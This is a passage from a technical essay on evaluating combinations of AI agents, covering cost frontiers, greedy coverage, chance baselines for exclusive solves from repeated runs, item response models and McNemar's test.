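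In the security study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, running all 33 challenges cost $727 with CAI, $1,279 with GCAI, $1,713 with Codex and $5,122 with Claude. The 15 possible groups of these scaffolds are listed below from cheapest to most expensive, with solves taken from the main matrix. A group is on the frontier if it solved more challenges than every cheaper group.

| Group | Cost | Solved | On the frontier? | Cost of each extra solve |
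|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | $727 | 7 | Yes | $104 |
| GCAI | $1,279 | 10 | Yes | $184 |
| Codex | $1,713 | 15 | Yes | $87 |
| GCAI, CAI | $2,006 | 13 | No | |
| Codex, CAI | $2,440 | 16 | Yes | $727 |
| Codex, GCAI | $2,992 | 15 | No | |
| Codex, GCAI, CAI | $3,719 | 16 | No | |
| Claude | $5,122 | 15 | No | |
| Claude, CAI | $5,849 | 16 | No | |
| Claude, GCAI | $6,401 | 15 | No | |
| Claude, Codex | $6,835 | 16 | No | |
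| Claude, GCAI, CAI | $7,128 | 16 | No | |
| Claude, Codex, CAI | $7,562 | 17 | Yes | $5,122 |
| Claude, Codex, GCAI | $8,114 | 16 | No | |
| All four | $8,841 | 17 | No | |

The last column compares each frontier group with the one before it. The sixteenth solve costs $727, and the seventeenth costs $5,122, which is the full cost of running Claude.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend running Codex first, then adding Claude, then CAI. Those are the right three scaffolds, but for anyone who stops after two, CAI is the better second choice because Codex and CAI solved 16 tasks for $2,440, while Codex and Claude solved 16 for $6,835.

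The study's own table of all 15 groups can't be used to check this because it belongs to the study's other set of results. Its caption cites the main cost table as the source, but its costs of $118 for CAI and $3,312 for all four scaffolds don't match that table. The study's claim that CAI is in every Pareto-optimal group is also wrong for both sets of results, since Codex alone is on both frontiers.

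Mistral Vibe, the fifth scaffold, also changes the frontier, although the authors conclude that it doesn't. It solved ten challenges for $970, so it dominates GCAI, which solved ten for $1,279. It has one exclusive solve, so adding it to Codex and CAI would bring their total to at least 17 challenges for $3,410, less than half the price of getting 17 with Claude.

Which frontier group to buy depends on what a solve is worth. If every solved challenge has the same value, the best choices are:

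| Value of one solve | Best group |
|---|---|
| Under $104 | None |
| $104 to $123 | CAI |
| $123 to $727 | Codex |
| $727 to $5,122 | Codex and CAI |
| Over $5,122 | Codex, CAI and Claude |

GCAI is on the frontier but is never the best choice. If a solve is worth enough to justify GCAI over CAI, Codex is better than both, because it solved five more challenges than GCAI for only $434 more.

### Cost frontiers on a leaderboard

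In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) drew cost frontiers on a larger scale, plotting every system's accuracy against its cost on each of nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. They made 21,730 runs with nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total.

Higher spending often did not improve accuracy. The most expensive model was on the cost-accuracy frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks, and on average fewer than a third of the models were on it. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577 and scored about two percentage points lower.

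Kapoor and colleagues join the frontier points with straight lines because a user can mix two systems by choosing between them at random for each task. This is why GCAI falls below the frontier in the security study. Sending each challenge to Codex with 56% probability, and otherwise to CAI, would cost $1,279 on average, the same as GCAI, and solve about 11.5 challenges instead of GCAI's ten.

Frontiers measured in dollars also go out of date when prices change. Kapoor and colleagues note that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so they drew a second set of frontiers measured in tokens, the small pieces of text models process. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier for only one.

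The security study's costs are also sensitive to token pricing. The bills for Claude and Codex both work out to about $5 per million tokens, with input and output charged at the same rate. Nearly all of those tokens were input, much of it earlier conversation that the scaffold resent at each turn. The seventeenth solve could cost much less if a provider charged less for repeated text.

Most of the leaderboard's results come from single runs because repeat runs would have cost too much. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and Princeton University's *HAL*, the leaderboard's website, has paused adding new ones. Arena's *agent categories and cost* describes a newer leaderboard that has a frontier view and calculates the price per task from users' real sessions.

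These frontiers compare individual systems, so they can't show which ones to combine. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, Princeton University lists two systems that both scored 9.2%, one for $1.74 and the other for $111.11. The more expensive system is a poor choice on its own, but the totals don't show whether it solved different problems. A dominated system can still belong to a Pareto-optimal group, as Claude does in the security study.

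### When there are too many groups to list

The number of possible groups doubles with each extra system, so the top fifty entries on SWE-bench Verified would make about 1.1 quadrillion. Choosing at most $k$ systems that together solve as many tasks as possible is a *maximum coverage* problem. The usual shortcut is the *greedy method*, which starts with the system that solved the most tasks, then repeatedly adds whichever system solves the most tasks that the group has missed.

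The greedy method can miss the best group. In the invented matrix of three systems, A and B tie for the highest total. If the method starts with A, it chooses a pair that solves six tasks, but B and C together solve seven.

There is a limit to how badly it can do. Suppose the best possible group of $k$ systems solves $M$ tasks, and the greedy group has solved $c$ so far. The best group solves at least $M - c$ tasks that the greedy group has missed. Since it has only $k$ members, at least one of them must solve $(M-c)/k$ or more of those tasks, and the greedy method will add that system or a better one. Each step therefore closes at least $1/k$ of the remaining gap. After $k$ steps, the greedy group has solved at least

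$$M\left[1 - \left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)^k\right] \;\geq\; M\left(1-\frac{1}{e}\right) \approx 0.63M$$

The guarantee is 75% of the best possible coverage for two systems, and it falls towards 63% as the number of systems, *k*, grows. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, prove the same guarantee for choosing partners that solve what an existing language model misses. No efficient method can guarantee a better fraction on every possible set of results unless a widely held conjecture about computational difficulty is false. *The Ground-Set-Cost Budgeted Maximum Coverage Problem* credits this result to Feige.

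The argument assumes that every system costs the same. When prices differ and the budget is fixed, adding the system with the most new solves per dollar can yield far fewer solves than the budget allows. With $2,000 to spend in the security study, the first choice under this rule is CAI, at $104 per solve. The remaining $1,273 is not enough for Codex and is $6 short of the cost of GCAI. The total therefore stays at seven solves, even though Codex alone would have solved 15 within the budget.

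A simple fix is to compare the result with the best single system the budget allows and keep whichever solved more tasks. This guarantees at least 31% of the best possible coverage. In *The budgeted maximum coverage problem*, Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999) raised this guarantee to the full 63% by trying many small starting groups, completing each greedily and keeping the best result.

### Stopping early and running in parallel

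Adding up the members' costs gives the right total only if every system attempts every task. If a buyer can check answers reliably, as with flags, they can run the systems one at a time on each task and stop at the first success. The order affects the cost but not which tasks the group solves.

Suppose system 1 costs $c_1$ per task and succeeds with probability $p_1$, and system 2 costs $c_2$ and succeeds independently with probability $p_2$. Running system 1 first, and system 2 only if system 1 fails, costs $c_1 + (1-p_1)c_2$ on average. This is cheaper than the reverse order when $c_1/p_1 < c_2/p_2$, so the system with the lower cost per success should go first.

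If each scaffold cost the same on every challenge, running CAI first, then Codex on the 26 challenges CAI failed, then Claude on the remaining 17 would cost about $4,700 instead of $7,562. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the later scaffolds would mostly skip easy challenges, which they would have finished quickly and cheaply.

The parallel campaign stopped work on each challenge at the first correct flag, yet it cost $7,322, only 17% less than the $8,841 for running all four scaffolds separately. Solved challenges took 5.7 minutes on average and unsolved ones took 83.8 minutes, so the 16 unsolved challenges used more than 22 of the campaign's 24 hours.

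When most of the money is spent on failed runs, a good rule for when to give up can save more than running the systems in a good order. GCAI restarts after each failed attempt until time runs out. In the study's other set of results, eight runs that timed out this way solved nothing and accounted for about $700 of GCAI's $1,023 total cost.

Parallel runs mainly save time. Running Codex, CAI and Claude one after another took 61.1 hours, while the parallel campaign took 24.0 hours and also solved 17 challenges.

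The blackboard version, in which scaffolds shared notes, did better on every measure, with 19 solves for $5,480 in 20.2 hours. It would replace the $7,562 group on the frontier, but luck may account for much of the advantage. CAI newly solved `randsubware` and `noisy_crc` without notes, in under five minutes each, against time limits of 120 and 150 minutes. Those two solves saved more than four hours, enough to explain the whole difference in time between the two campaigns.

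### More runs of the same system

The table of 15 groups omits the obvious alternative of running one system several times. Running Codex four times on every challenge would cost $6,852, less than the $7,562 for Codex, CAI and Claude. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues didn't measure how many challenges those four runs would solve between them, so the table can't show whether three different scaffolds are better value.

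Codex would match the group's 17 challenges if three more runs solved just two that it had failed. If it had a 20% chance per run of solving each of four challenges among the 18 it failed, three more runs would solve each of those four with probability $1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$, for an average gain of about two.

The closest measurement of repeated runs is alias2-mini's pass@3 score of 16 out of 33, though those attempts had different limits, including a spending cap of $40 per challenge. The 16 solves cost at most $1,320 if the cap covered all three attempts, or $3,960 if it applied to each attempt separately. Codex and CAI solved 16 for $2,440, so the score doesn't show whether that pair costs less than repeated runs, but it does make the last $5,122 look hard to justify.

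Research on older algorithms shows that running several copies of one program can work better than running a mix of programs. In *Algorithm Portfolio Design*, Gomes and Selman (2013; first presented in 1997) studied two randomized programs that fill a grid so that no symbol repeats in any row or column. One program was more likely to finish very quickly, and the other was better when the search ran longer. They ran each program 10,000 times, then calculated the average time various mixtures would take if all the copies ran in parallel and the search ended when the first one finished.

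| Processors | Mixture with the lowest average search time |
|---|---|
| 2 | Two copies of the program that was better at long searches |
| 5 | Two copies of the quick starter and three of the other |
| 20 | Twenty copies of the quick starter |

Neither program was better throughout, but running a mixture of the two beat running only one of them just when there were five processors. With 20 copies of the program that did better early on, at least one was likely to finish quickly by chance, so mixing in the other program didn't help. The right mixture therefore depends on how many runs the budget allows, and a single run of each program wouldn't have been enough to find it.

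Variety does help in other cases. In *How Sequential Algorithm Portfolios can Benefit Black Box Optimization*, Dinu, Vermetten and Doerr (2026) divided a fixed budget of 10,000 evaluations among programs that search for the minimum of a mathematical function, and allowed the same program to appear more than once. They scored each approach by its average chance of reaching a range of accuracy targets. On 24 test functions, the best single program scored 0.62 and the mixture scored 0.71. Dividing the budget equally among repeated runs of one program also did worse on average than the mixtures. The best mixture for a small budget was often a poor starting point for a larger one.

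Evidence on language models is less favourable to variety. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) measures the range of ideas that models produce, not the tasks they solve. With the total number of outputs held fixed, a mixture of ten model configurations beat the average single configuration on all three tasks, but it beat the best single configuration on only one task, by a small margin.

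A fair comparison therefore treats "Codex twice" and "Codex four times" as separate combinations, each with its own cost and union of solved tasks. This requires several runs of each system on each task, which most published result matrices don't include.

### Choosing and scoring on the same tasks

A group of systems chosen because it did best on one set of tasks will usually do less well on new ones. Suppose a buyer has one system and is considering ten possible partners. Each would add one solve on average, but the number varies by chance between tests (independently for each partner, following a Poisson distribution). The partner that does best in a single test will appear to add about 2.7 solves. On a new set of similar tasks, it will add one on average, like the others.

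Shihab and colleagues warn that choosing a group of systems and scoring it on the same data leads to "selection optimism". Dinu and colleagues' mixtures have this problem, because the same archived results were used to build and score them. The remedy is to choose the group on some of the tasks and score it on *held-out* tasks, which played no part in the choice. Shihab and colleagues split each of their datasets in half, made their choices on one half and used the other for a single final test.

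In the security study, adding a partner to Codex would show no gain if the partner were chosen on half the tasks and tested on the other, held-out half. CAI solved only one challenge that Codex missed, `back_to_the_past`. If that challenge falls in the half used for choosing, CAI looks useful but adds nothing on the held-out half. If it falls in the held-out half, the first half gives no reason to add CAI. The same is true of Claude and its one extra challenge. CAI and Claude may still be useful partners, but splitting the tasks can't confirm a gain that rests on one task.

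Choosing the best *single* system after seeing the results creates a bias in the opposite direction. The winner probably had some good luck, which makes using it alone look better than it is. Shihab and colleagues prove that, when the group is fixed in advance, the measured gap between its union and its best member is, on average, either accurate or too small.

They also calculate how uncertain the gap is after accounting for the choice of best member. The best of eight small language models solved 66% of 200 mathematics problems, while 86% were solved by at least one of the eight, a gap of 20 percentage points. A standard 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 15 to 26 points. Their interval, which accounts for the choice and is deliberately cautious, runs from 4 to 36 points.

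## How many exclusive solves would arise by chance?

Suppose someone enters the same system in a comparison $K$ times under different names. The copies have the same strengths, so every exclusive solve is luck. The expected number of exclusive solves among these copies is the *identical-systems baseline*, which can be compared with the count from a real comparison.

### One system entered several times

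Let $p$ be the system's chance of solving a given task in one run, and let the runs be independent. A particular copy is the only one to solve the task if it succeeds and the other $K-1$ copies fail, which has probability $p(1-p)^{K-1}$. Any of the $K$ copies could be the lucky one, so

$$P(\text{exactly one copy solves the task}) = K\,p\,(1-p)^{K-1}$$

Suppose four copies of a system attempt eight tasks, and each copy solves each task with probability $p = 0.25$. Each task then has a 42% chance of being an exclusive solve, so there are about 3.4 exclusive solves on average. The union averages 5.5 tasks, while a single copy averages two. The four main scaffolds in the security study had three exclusive solves between them. If eight of the study's 33 tasks were like these, that would be enough to produce that many by chance.

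Tasks that a system always solves or never solves contribute nothing. The chance of an exclusive solve is highest at $p = 1/K$, where one copy succeeds on average. It is 50% there for two copies and 42% for four, and it never drops below 37% however many copies enter. Larger groups therefore get their exclusive solves from harder tasks:

| Success probability | 2 copies | 4 copies | 10 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
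| 0.02 | 4% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 18% | 29% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 0.90 | 18% | 0.4% | 0% |

As with pass@k, a system's total score isn't enough to work out the baseline. Suppose a system solves half of 100 tasks on average. If it has a 50% chance on every task, four copies will have 25 exclusive solves between them on average. If it has a 90% chance on half the tasks and a 10% chance on the rest, they will average about 15. If it always solves the same half and never solves the others, they will have none.

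### From a pass@k curve to a baseline

Benchmarks often publish repeated runs as a pass@k curve, and the baseline can be read off it. After $K-1$ runs of a system, one more run adds the tasks that it solves and all the earlier runs failed. For a single task, the gain is

$$\left[1-(1-p)^K\right] - \left[1-(1-p)^{K-1}\right] = p(1-p)^{K-1}$$

This is also the chance that a particular copy has an exclusive solve. The two stay equal when averaged over tasks, whatever the mix of difficulties, so for $N$ tasks

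$$\text{expected exclusive solves among } K \text{ copies} = N K\left(\text{pass@}K - \text{pass@}(K-1)\right)$$

Without the factor $K$, the formula gives the expected number of exclusive solves for one copy, which is the number of tasks gained from one more run. A real system's exclusive solves should be compared with the same kind of gain. If a system in a group of four has five exclusive solves, that count should be compared with the number of tasks that another run of one of the other three would have added.

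*The test your agent never took*, a blog post from the evaluation vendor LayerLens, reports two runs of Qwen3.7 Max on SWE-bench Verified. The runs scored 70.6% and 72.8%, an average of 71.7%, and 77% of the tasks passed at least once. A second run therefore added an average of 5.3 percentage points, which means the two runs disagreed on $2 \times 500 \times 0.053 = 53$ tasks. The top two entries that Liu and colleagues compared on the same benchmark had only 36 exclusive solves between them, so two different systems had fewer than one system run twice. Those entries scored higher, at 79%, which left less room for disagreement.

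The usual way to estimate pass@k is to make $m$ runs, with $m$ at least as large as $k$, and imagine drawing $k$ of them at random. If the system solved task $i$ in $c_i$ of its $m$ runs, then

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1 - \binom{m-c_i}{k}\bigg/\binom{m}{k}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ draws are failures. A task with three successes in ten runs has an estimated pass@2 of 53%. Substituting the observed 30% into $1-(1-p)^2$ gives 51%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The identity for exclusive solves also holds exactly for these estimates, because drawing $K$ of the recorded runs is the same as entering $K$ copies.

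Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, ran three models 30 times on each of 500 mathematics problems, which is enough to compare a pair of different models with pairs of copies of the same model. Two of the models, NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano and Nemotron Super, each averaged 96.1%.

| One run each | Union | Expected exclusive solves |
|---|---|---|
| Nano and Nano | 97.54% | 14.1 |
| Super and Super | 97.27% | 11.8 |
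| Nano and Super | 97.70% | 15.9 |

Two runs of the same model would have produced most of the 16 exclusive solves between Nano and Super. Adding Super to a run of Nano solves about eight more problems, while adding a second run of Nano solves about seven more. Using a different model therefore gains less than one problem in 500, and Super took nearly five times as long to run.

### What repeated runs of coding agents look like

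Agents that work through many steps have more chances to diverge from one run to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open-weight models in two scaffolds at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total.

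The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points, or 11 to 30 tasks. Runs still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Small numerical differences in how the hardware computes each word were enough to make runs diverge, usually within the first 1% of the text. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B had the same first 93 tokens, but then the wording of the next step differed slightly, which led to different searches of the code. One run put its repair in the wrong place and failed, while the other succeeded. The task would have counted as an exclusive solve if the two runs had been labelled as different systems.

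Bjarnason and colleagues also report how many tasks each agent solved at least once in five runs, and how many it solved in all five. These are the union and the core of five identical systems:

| | DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | Devstral-2 in nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average single run (pass@1) | 34.4%, or 172 tasks | 63.5%, or about 318 |
| Union of five (pass@5) | 52.9%, or about 265 | 76.2%, or 381 |
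| Core of five | 15.5%, or about 78 | 49.1%, or about 246 |

If the five columns of DeepSWE-preview results were labeled as five different systems, they would look like strong evidence of complementarity. The union is 92 tasks larger than a typical member's solve set, and the core is less than a third of the union.

Calculating the expected number of exclusive solves requires pass@4, which Bjarnason and colleagues plot without printing a value, but pass@1 and pass@5 are enough to set an upper limit. Each further run adds no more solves on average than the one before it, so the fifth run can account for at most a quarter of the gain from runs two to five. The expected number of exclusive solves is therefore at most about 116 for five copies of DeepSWE-preview and about 79 for five copies of Devstral-2. Rough central estimates are 57 and 35, assuming that success probabilities across tasks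 follow a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) fitted to pass@1 and pass@5.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps between union and core. *SWE Atlas* (2026), another coding benchmark, gave each configuration three runs per task, and the share of tasks solved in all three was typically a half to a third of the share solved at least once. In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development* (2025), three runs of one agent built the same software projects. All three runs met 796 of the projects' requirements, and another 526 were met by only one run each. A language model judged the results, so inconsistent grading may account for some of the 526. The researchers drew the overlaps as a Venn diagram and concluded that running the same agent several times could be worthwhile. If the diagram had been labeled with the names of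 three different agents, a reader might have taken it as a reason to use all three.

### Copies as a control group

Researchers can also run the copies alongside the real systems. In *More Programs or More Rolls?*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this with eight scaffolds written by language models and a baseline that asked the model once. As a control, they ran nine byte-identical copies of the baseline. All 18 entries used GLM-5.3-Flash and attempted each of 386 mathematics problems three times.

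For each problem, they picked in hindsight the entry with the best average over its three runs, then measured how far these picks beat the best single entry overall. The apparent gain was 2.33 percentage points for the varied group and 2.16 points for the copies. The true gain from choosing among identical copies is zero, so averaging three runs was far from enough to remove the effect of luck.

The written scaffolds differed from the baseline in repeatable ways, but almost always for the worse. On 100 problems, at least one scaffold lost to the baseline in all three runs. A scaffold beat the baseline in all three runs on only one problem, and that win came from how the grader handled "12th grade" when the expected answer was 12. Across all 27 runs per problem, both groups solved 98.70% of the problems at least once.

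Xu and colleagues' result shows that a two-point gain from hindsight selection is no evidence of specialties on these problems, since copies produce nearly the same gain. They don't conclude that the scaffolds lack useful specialties. In simulations, their test with three runs per entry missed even large ones.

### Systems that differ only in ability

Identical copies are a poor model for a group in which some systems are much better than others. A weaker system gets some exclusive solves without any special strength. If a stronger system solves each task with probability 0.6 and a weaker one with probability 0.3, the weaker one alone will solve, on average, $100 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 12$ tasks in 100.

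The stronger system has 42 exclusive solves, which brings the pair's total to 54. Two identical systems can't average more than 50 on 100 tasks, so this pair exceeds any identical-systems baseline even though neither system specializes.

Chen's third model, Llama-3.3-70B, had the same effect. It averaged only 76% on the mathematics problems. One run of each of the three models gives about 11.7 exclusive solves on average, and three runs of Nano give about 6.8, but the union is 97.99% in both cases. Because Llama fails so often, more of the other two models' solves are exclusive. Llama adds about one and a half problems to the union of Nano and Super, while a third run of Nano adds just over two to the union of the first two. The total number of exclusive solves can therefore mislead when abilities differ, and it is better to compare how many problems each system adds to the union.

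The figure of 12 also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. A better baseline lets the tasks vary, using an *item response model*. These models come from educational testing, where they estimate the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question from a table of right and wrong answers. The simplest is the *Rasch model*, which gives each system $a$ one ability $\theta_a$ and each task $t$ one difficulty $\beta_t$:

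$$P(a \text{ solves } t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_a-\beta_t)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. Under this model, a stronger system's odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are higher than a weaker system's by the same factor on every task. In the example, the odds are 1.5 and 0.43, a factor of 3.5. Keeping that factor and changing the difficulty gives:

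| Task | Stronger system | Weaker system | Only the weaker system solves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 84% | 4.2% |
| Middling | 60% | 30% | 12.0% |
| Hard | 10% | 3% | 2.8% |

On 100 tasks split equally among these three kinds, the weaker system would have about six exclusive solves instead of 12. Both systems usually solve the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, so the weaker system has fewer chances to solve a task that the stronger one fails.

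Whatever a task's difficulty, the stronger system is 3.5 times as likely as the weaker one to be the only one of the two that solves it. The weaker system should therefore get two of every nine exclusive solves between the pair. If it got most of the exclusive solves on, say, cryptography tasks and very few on other tasks, a difference in general ability could not explain the pattern.

For a larger group, the expected number of exclusive solves for system $a$ comes from adding up, over all tasks, the chance that $a$ succeeds and every other system fails:

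$$E_a = \sum_t P_{at}\prod_{b \neq a}(1-P_{bt})$$

*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of defensive security work, provides realistic success rates for the formula. It fitted a Rasch model to the results of 11 agents that had each attempted 250 tasks four times. The agents fell into three tiers, with predicted success rates of 77%, 61% and 42% on the task of median difficulty. If one agent from each tier attempted 100 tasks of that difficulty, the formula gives about 17 exclusive solves for the top agent, eight for the middle one and four for the bottom one. Four exclusive solves by the bottom agent would therefore not, on their own, give a buyer reason to think it had a specialty.

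A single ability score per system describes agents' results fairly well. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a Rasch model fitted to agents' results had an AUC of 0.937, which means it would give a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. But much of that accuracy could come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, so systems could still have specialties. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) splits ability into a part for the language model and a part for the scaffold. On four coding benchmarks, this predicted results about as well as a separate ability for every combination. An ability-only baseline may therefore be possible even for a pairing of model and scaffold that has few results of its own.

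These models can't show whether an exclusive solve was luck if each system attempted each task only once. If only one system solved a task, a fitted Rasch model will rate the task as hard and treat the success as luck, even if that system would solve it every time. The fitted difficulty also reflects other features of the task, such as an unusually strict grader.

More elaborate item response models can pick out systems that break the pattern. *Comprehensive Algorithm Portfolio Evaluation using Item Response Theory* (Kandanaarachchi and Smith-Miles, 2023) applies them to groups of algorithms and calls an algorithm "anomalous" if it does better on harder problems than on easier ones. A Rasch model cannot represent such a system. An exclusive solve from an anomalous system is more interesting than one from a system that is merely weaker than its rivals.

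### Running every system or choosing one

A union from one run of each system is a fair estimate of what someone would achieve by running all of them on every task, provided they fixed the group in advance and can recognise a correct answer. But it overstates what a *selector* can achieve. A selector chooses one system for each task before seeing any answers, so it gets only one run per task, and its chance of success is at most that of the best system for that task. With two copies of a system that has a 50% chance of solving each task, the union would be 75% on average, but a selector would solve only 50%.

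Cameron and colleagues identified this problem in research on logic solvers. Researchers there routinely used the virtual best solver, calculated from one run of each solver, as the target for selectors. If a randomized solver's running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of ten copies will average 70 seconds. The virtual best solver then appears ten times as fast as the only solver available. They note that one randomized solver in a group is enough to cause some bias.

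To measure the effect on real solvers, they took 21 randomized solvers and 50 randomly generated problems from the SAT competitions, plus 12 solvers and 44 problems from a family of small but difficult ones. Every solver made 50 runs at each problem in its set, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per run. They then compared two versions of the virtual best solver:

- The usual version takes one run of each solver and keeps the fastest.
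- The corrected version finds the solver with the best average over its 50 runs on that problem, then uses typical runs of that solver.

The usual virtual best solver appeared to solve about 10% more problems than the corrected one across a wide range of time limits. On the randomly generated problems, with each failure counted as 50,000 seconds, the best single solver averaged 21,350 seconds, the usual virtual best solver 5,961 and the corrected one 8,367. About 2,400 of the 15,400 seconds that a perfect selector seemed able to save were therefore due to luck. Existing selectors such as SATzilla were closer to the best achievable result than researchers had thought.

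The bias grew as Cameron and colleagues added solvers and shrank as they averaged more runs of each. It could have little effect on industrial problems, where randomized solvers accounted for only 4% of the virtual best solver's choices, compared with 81% on randomly generated problems. Language models normally behave like the randomized solvers. The bias can also affect people who run systems in parallel if they have more systems than processors, because they still have to choose which ones to run.

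Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, gives the difference between the two targets as a formula. Let $p^*$ be the highest success probability in the group on a given task. If the runs are independent, then

$$\text{union} - \text{best selector} = (1-p^*)\left[1-\prod_{\text{others}}(1-p_m)\right]$$

This is the chance that the best system fails and at least one other succeeds. It depends on whether the systems' results are independent. If two systems each succeed half the time, the chance that at least one succeeds could be 50% if they always succeed and fail together, or 100% if exactly one succeeds every time. Separate runs with their own randomness should be close to independent on a given task, but a server outage that hit both systems would make their results correlated.

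Two studies with repeated runs show how much the distinction can matter. Chen tested three models on mathematics problems. *The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports running 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents.

| | Best single model | Best possible selector | Union of one run each |
|---|---|---|---|
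| Chen, three models | 96.1% | 97.4% | 98.0% |
| Fowler and colleagues, 21 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.8% | 49.0% | 57.4% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a perfect selector could get only about half of the 16.6-point gain. Getting the rest requires running all 21 models on every task, which costs about $12.29 a task instead of $2.61, and having a free, perfect judge pick the correct answer. The selector figures are also estimates. Fowler and colleagues corrected theirs down from 50.4% because a model can have the best average over ten runs partly by luck.

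Fowler and colleagues report in their abstract that combining models and runs can cut errors by 82%. Most of them work at Martian, a company that develops ways to choose between models. The 82% figure compares ten runs of each of the 21 models, or 210 attempts at every task, with the average single run of the best model. Running the best model alone 210 times would have produced some of that improvement.

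## What can a few runs per system show about coverage?

The chance baselines assume known success probabilities, but researchers have to estimate those probabilities from a handful of runs. Calling a task an exclusive solve implies that one system can solve it and the others can't. The claim about the others is weaker, because a system might still be able to solve a task however many times it has failed, while one genuine success proves that it can.

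### What repeated failure rules out

A system that solves a task with probability $p$ fails $n$ independent runs in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on $p$, the highest success probability that is still reasonably compatible with the failures:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on success probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
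| 2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

One failed run is very weak evidence that a system can't solve a task. Even after five failures, the system might solve the task nearly half the time. A system with a 25% chance of success per run needs 11 runs to have a 95% chance of solving the task at least once.

These are upper limits rather than estimates, and they ignore anything else known about the task. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI systems on 68 open mathematical problems with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none. Including further attempts, GPT-6 Astra has solved five. Most of the remaining problems have had between two and five attempts. Judging by those failures alone, the success probability could be as high as 78% for a problem with two attempts and 45% for one with five. The real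 chances are surely much lower, given that mathematicians haven't solved these problems either.

The same arithmetic gives a lower limit on a model's success probability after repeated successes. GPT-5 Pro solved one FrontierMath Tier 4 problem in both of its runs, and Epoch AI reported that no other model had solved it. Two successes in two runs put the probability above 0.22, with 95% confidence. Another model that had failed the problem once could still have had a success probability of 0.95.

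### Many systems and many tasks

Adding more rivals with one run each does not make an exclusive solve more secure. Suppose nine other systems each fail a task once. Whether the solve stays exclusive depends on the chance that at least one of the nine would succeed in another round of one run each. The nine failures amount to one failed round, so the upper limit on that chance is again 0.95. Even if each system has only a 10% chance of solving the task, at least one will solve it in 61% of rounds.

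A large benchmark adds a selection problem. The 95% limit applies to a task chosen before seeing the results, but people notice exclusive solves because the other systems failed. If a system has a 25% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, it will fail all of its first five runs on about 24 of them. Any of those 24 could then be counted as another system's exclusive solve.

To be 95% sure that the system solves every one of the 100 tasks at least once, researchers would need 27 runs per task instead of 11. With ten such systems, they would need 35 runs per task for each system. The number of runs per task grows slowly, but the total would be 35,000.

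### Comparing two systems with McNemar's test

For a pair of systems, the exclusive solves are what statisticians call *discordant pairs*, the tasks on which the two results differ. *McNemar's test* asks whether one system has more of them than luck would explain. If the systems are equally good on average, each discordant task is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. With $b$ exclusive solves for one system and a smaller number $c$ for the other, the exact two-sided p-value is

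$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\bigg/2^{\,b+c}$$

If both systems have the same number of exclusive solves, the p-value is 1. If one has five and the other has none, the p-value is $2/32 \approx 0.06$, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. With six against none, it is 0.03.

The security matrix from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues includes a pair that split five to none:

| Pair | Only the first solved | Only the second solved | p-value |
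|---|---|---|---|
| Codex and Claude | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Codex and GCAI | 5 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Codex and CAI | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |
| GCAI and CAI | 6 | 3 | 0.51 |

Claude's comparisons with GCAI and CAI give the same figures as Codex's. Testing all six pairs creates six chances of a false alarm, so a standard adjustment, the Holm correction, requires the smallest p-value to be below $0.05/6 = 0.008$. No pair meets that standard.

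Even a very small p-value would be evidence about which system solves more tasks, not about whether to combine them. The three invented pairs that introduced underlying complementarity make this clear:

| Pair | Exclusive solves | p-value | Better than two runs of the best system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal systems | 25 and 25 | 1 | No |
| A stronger and a weaker system | 48 and 8 | Below one in a million | No |
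| Two specialists | 41 and 41 | 1 | Yes |

The test gives a significant result only for a pair that isn't worth combining, and it doesn't distinguish two specialists from two copies of the same system. The two SWE-bench leaders' 18 exclusive solves each therefore don't show whether they complement each other. A non-significant result also doesn't establish that two systems are equally good, as Liu and colleagues point out about their own tests on that benchmark.

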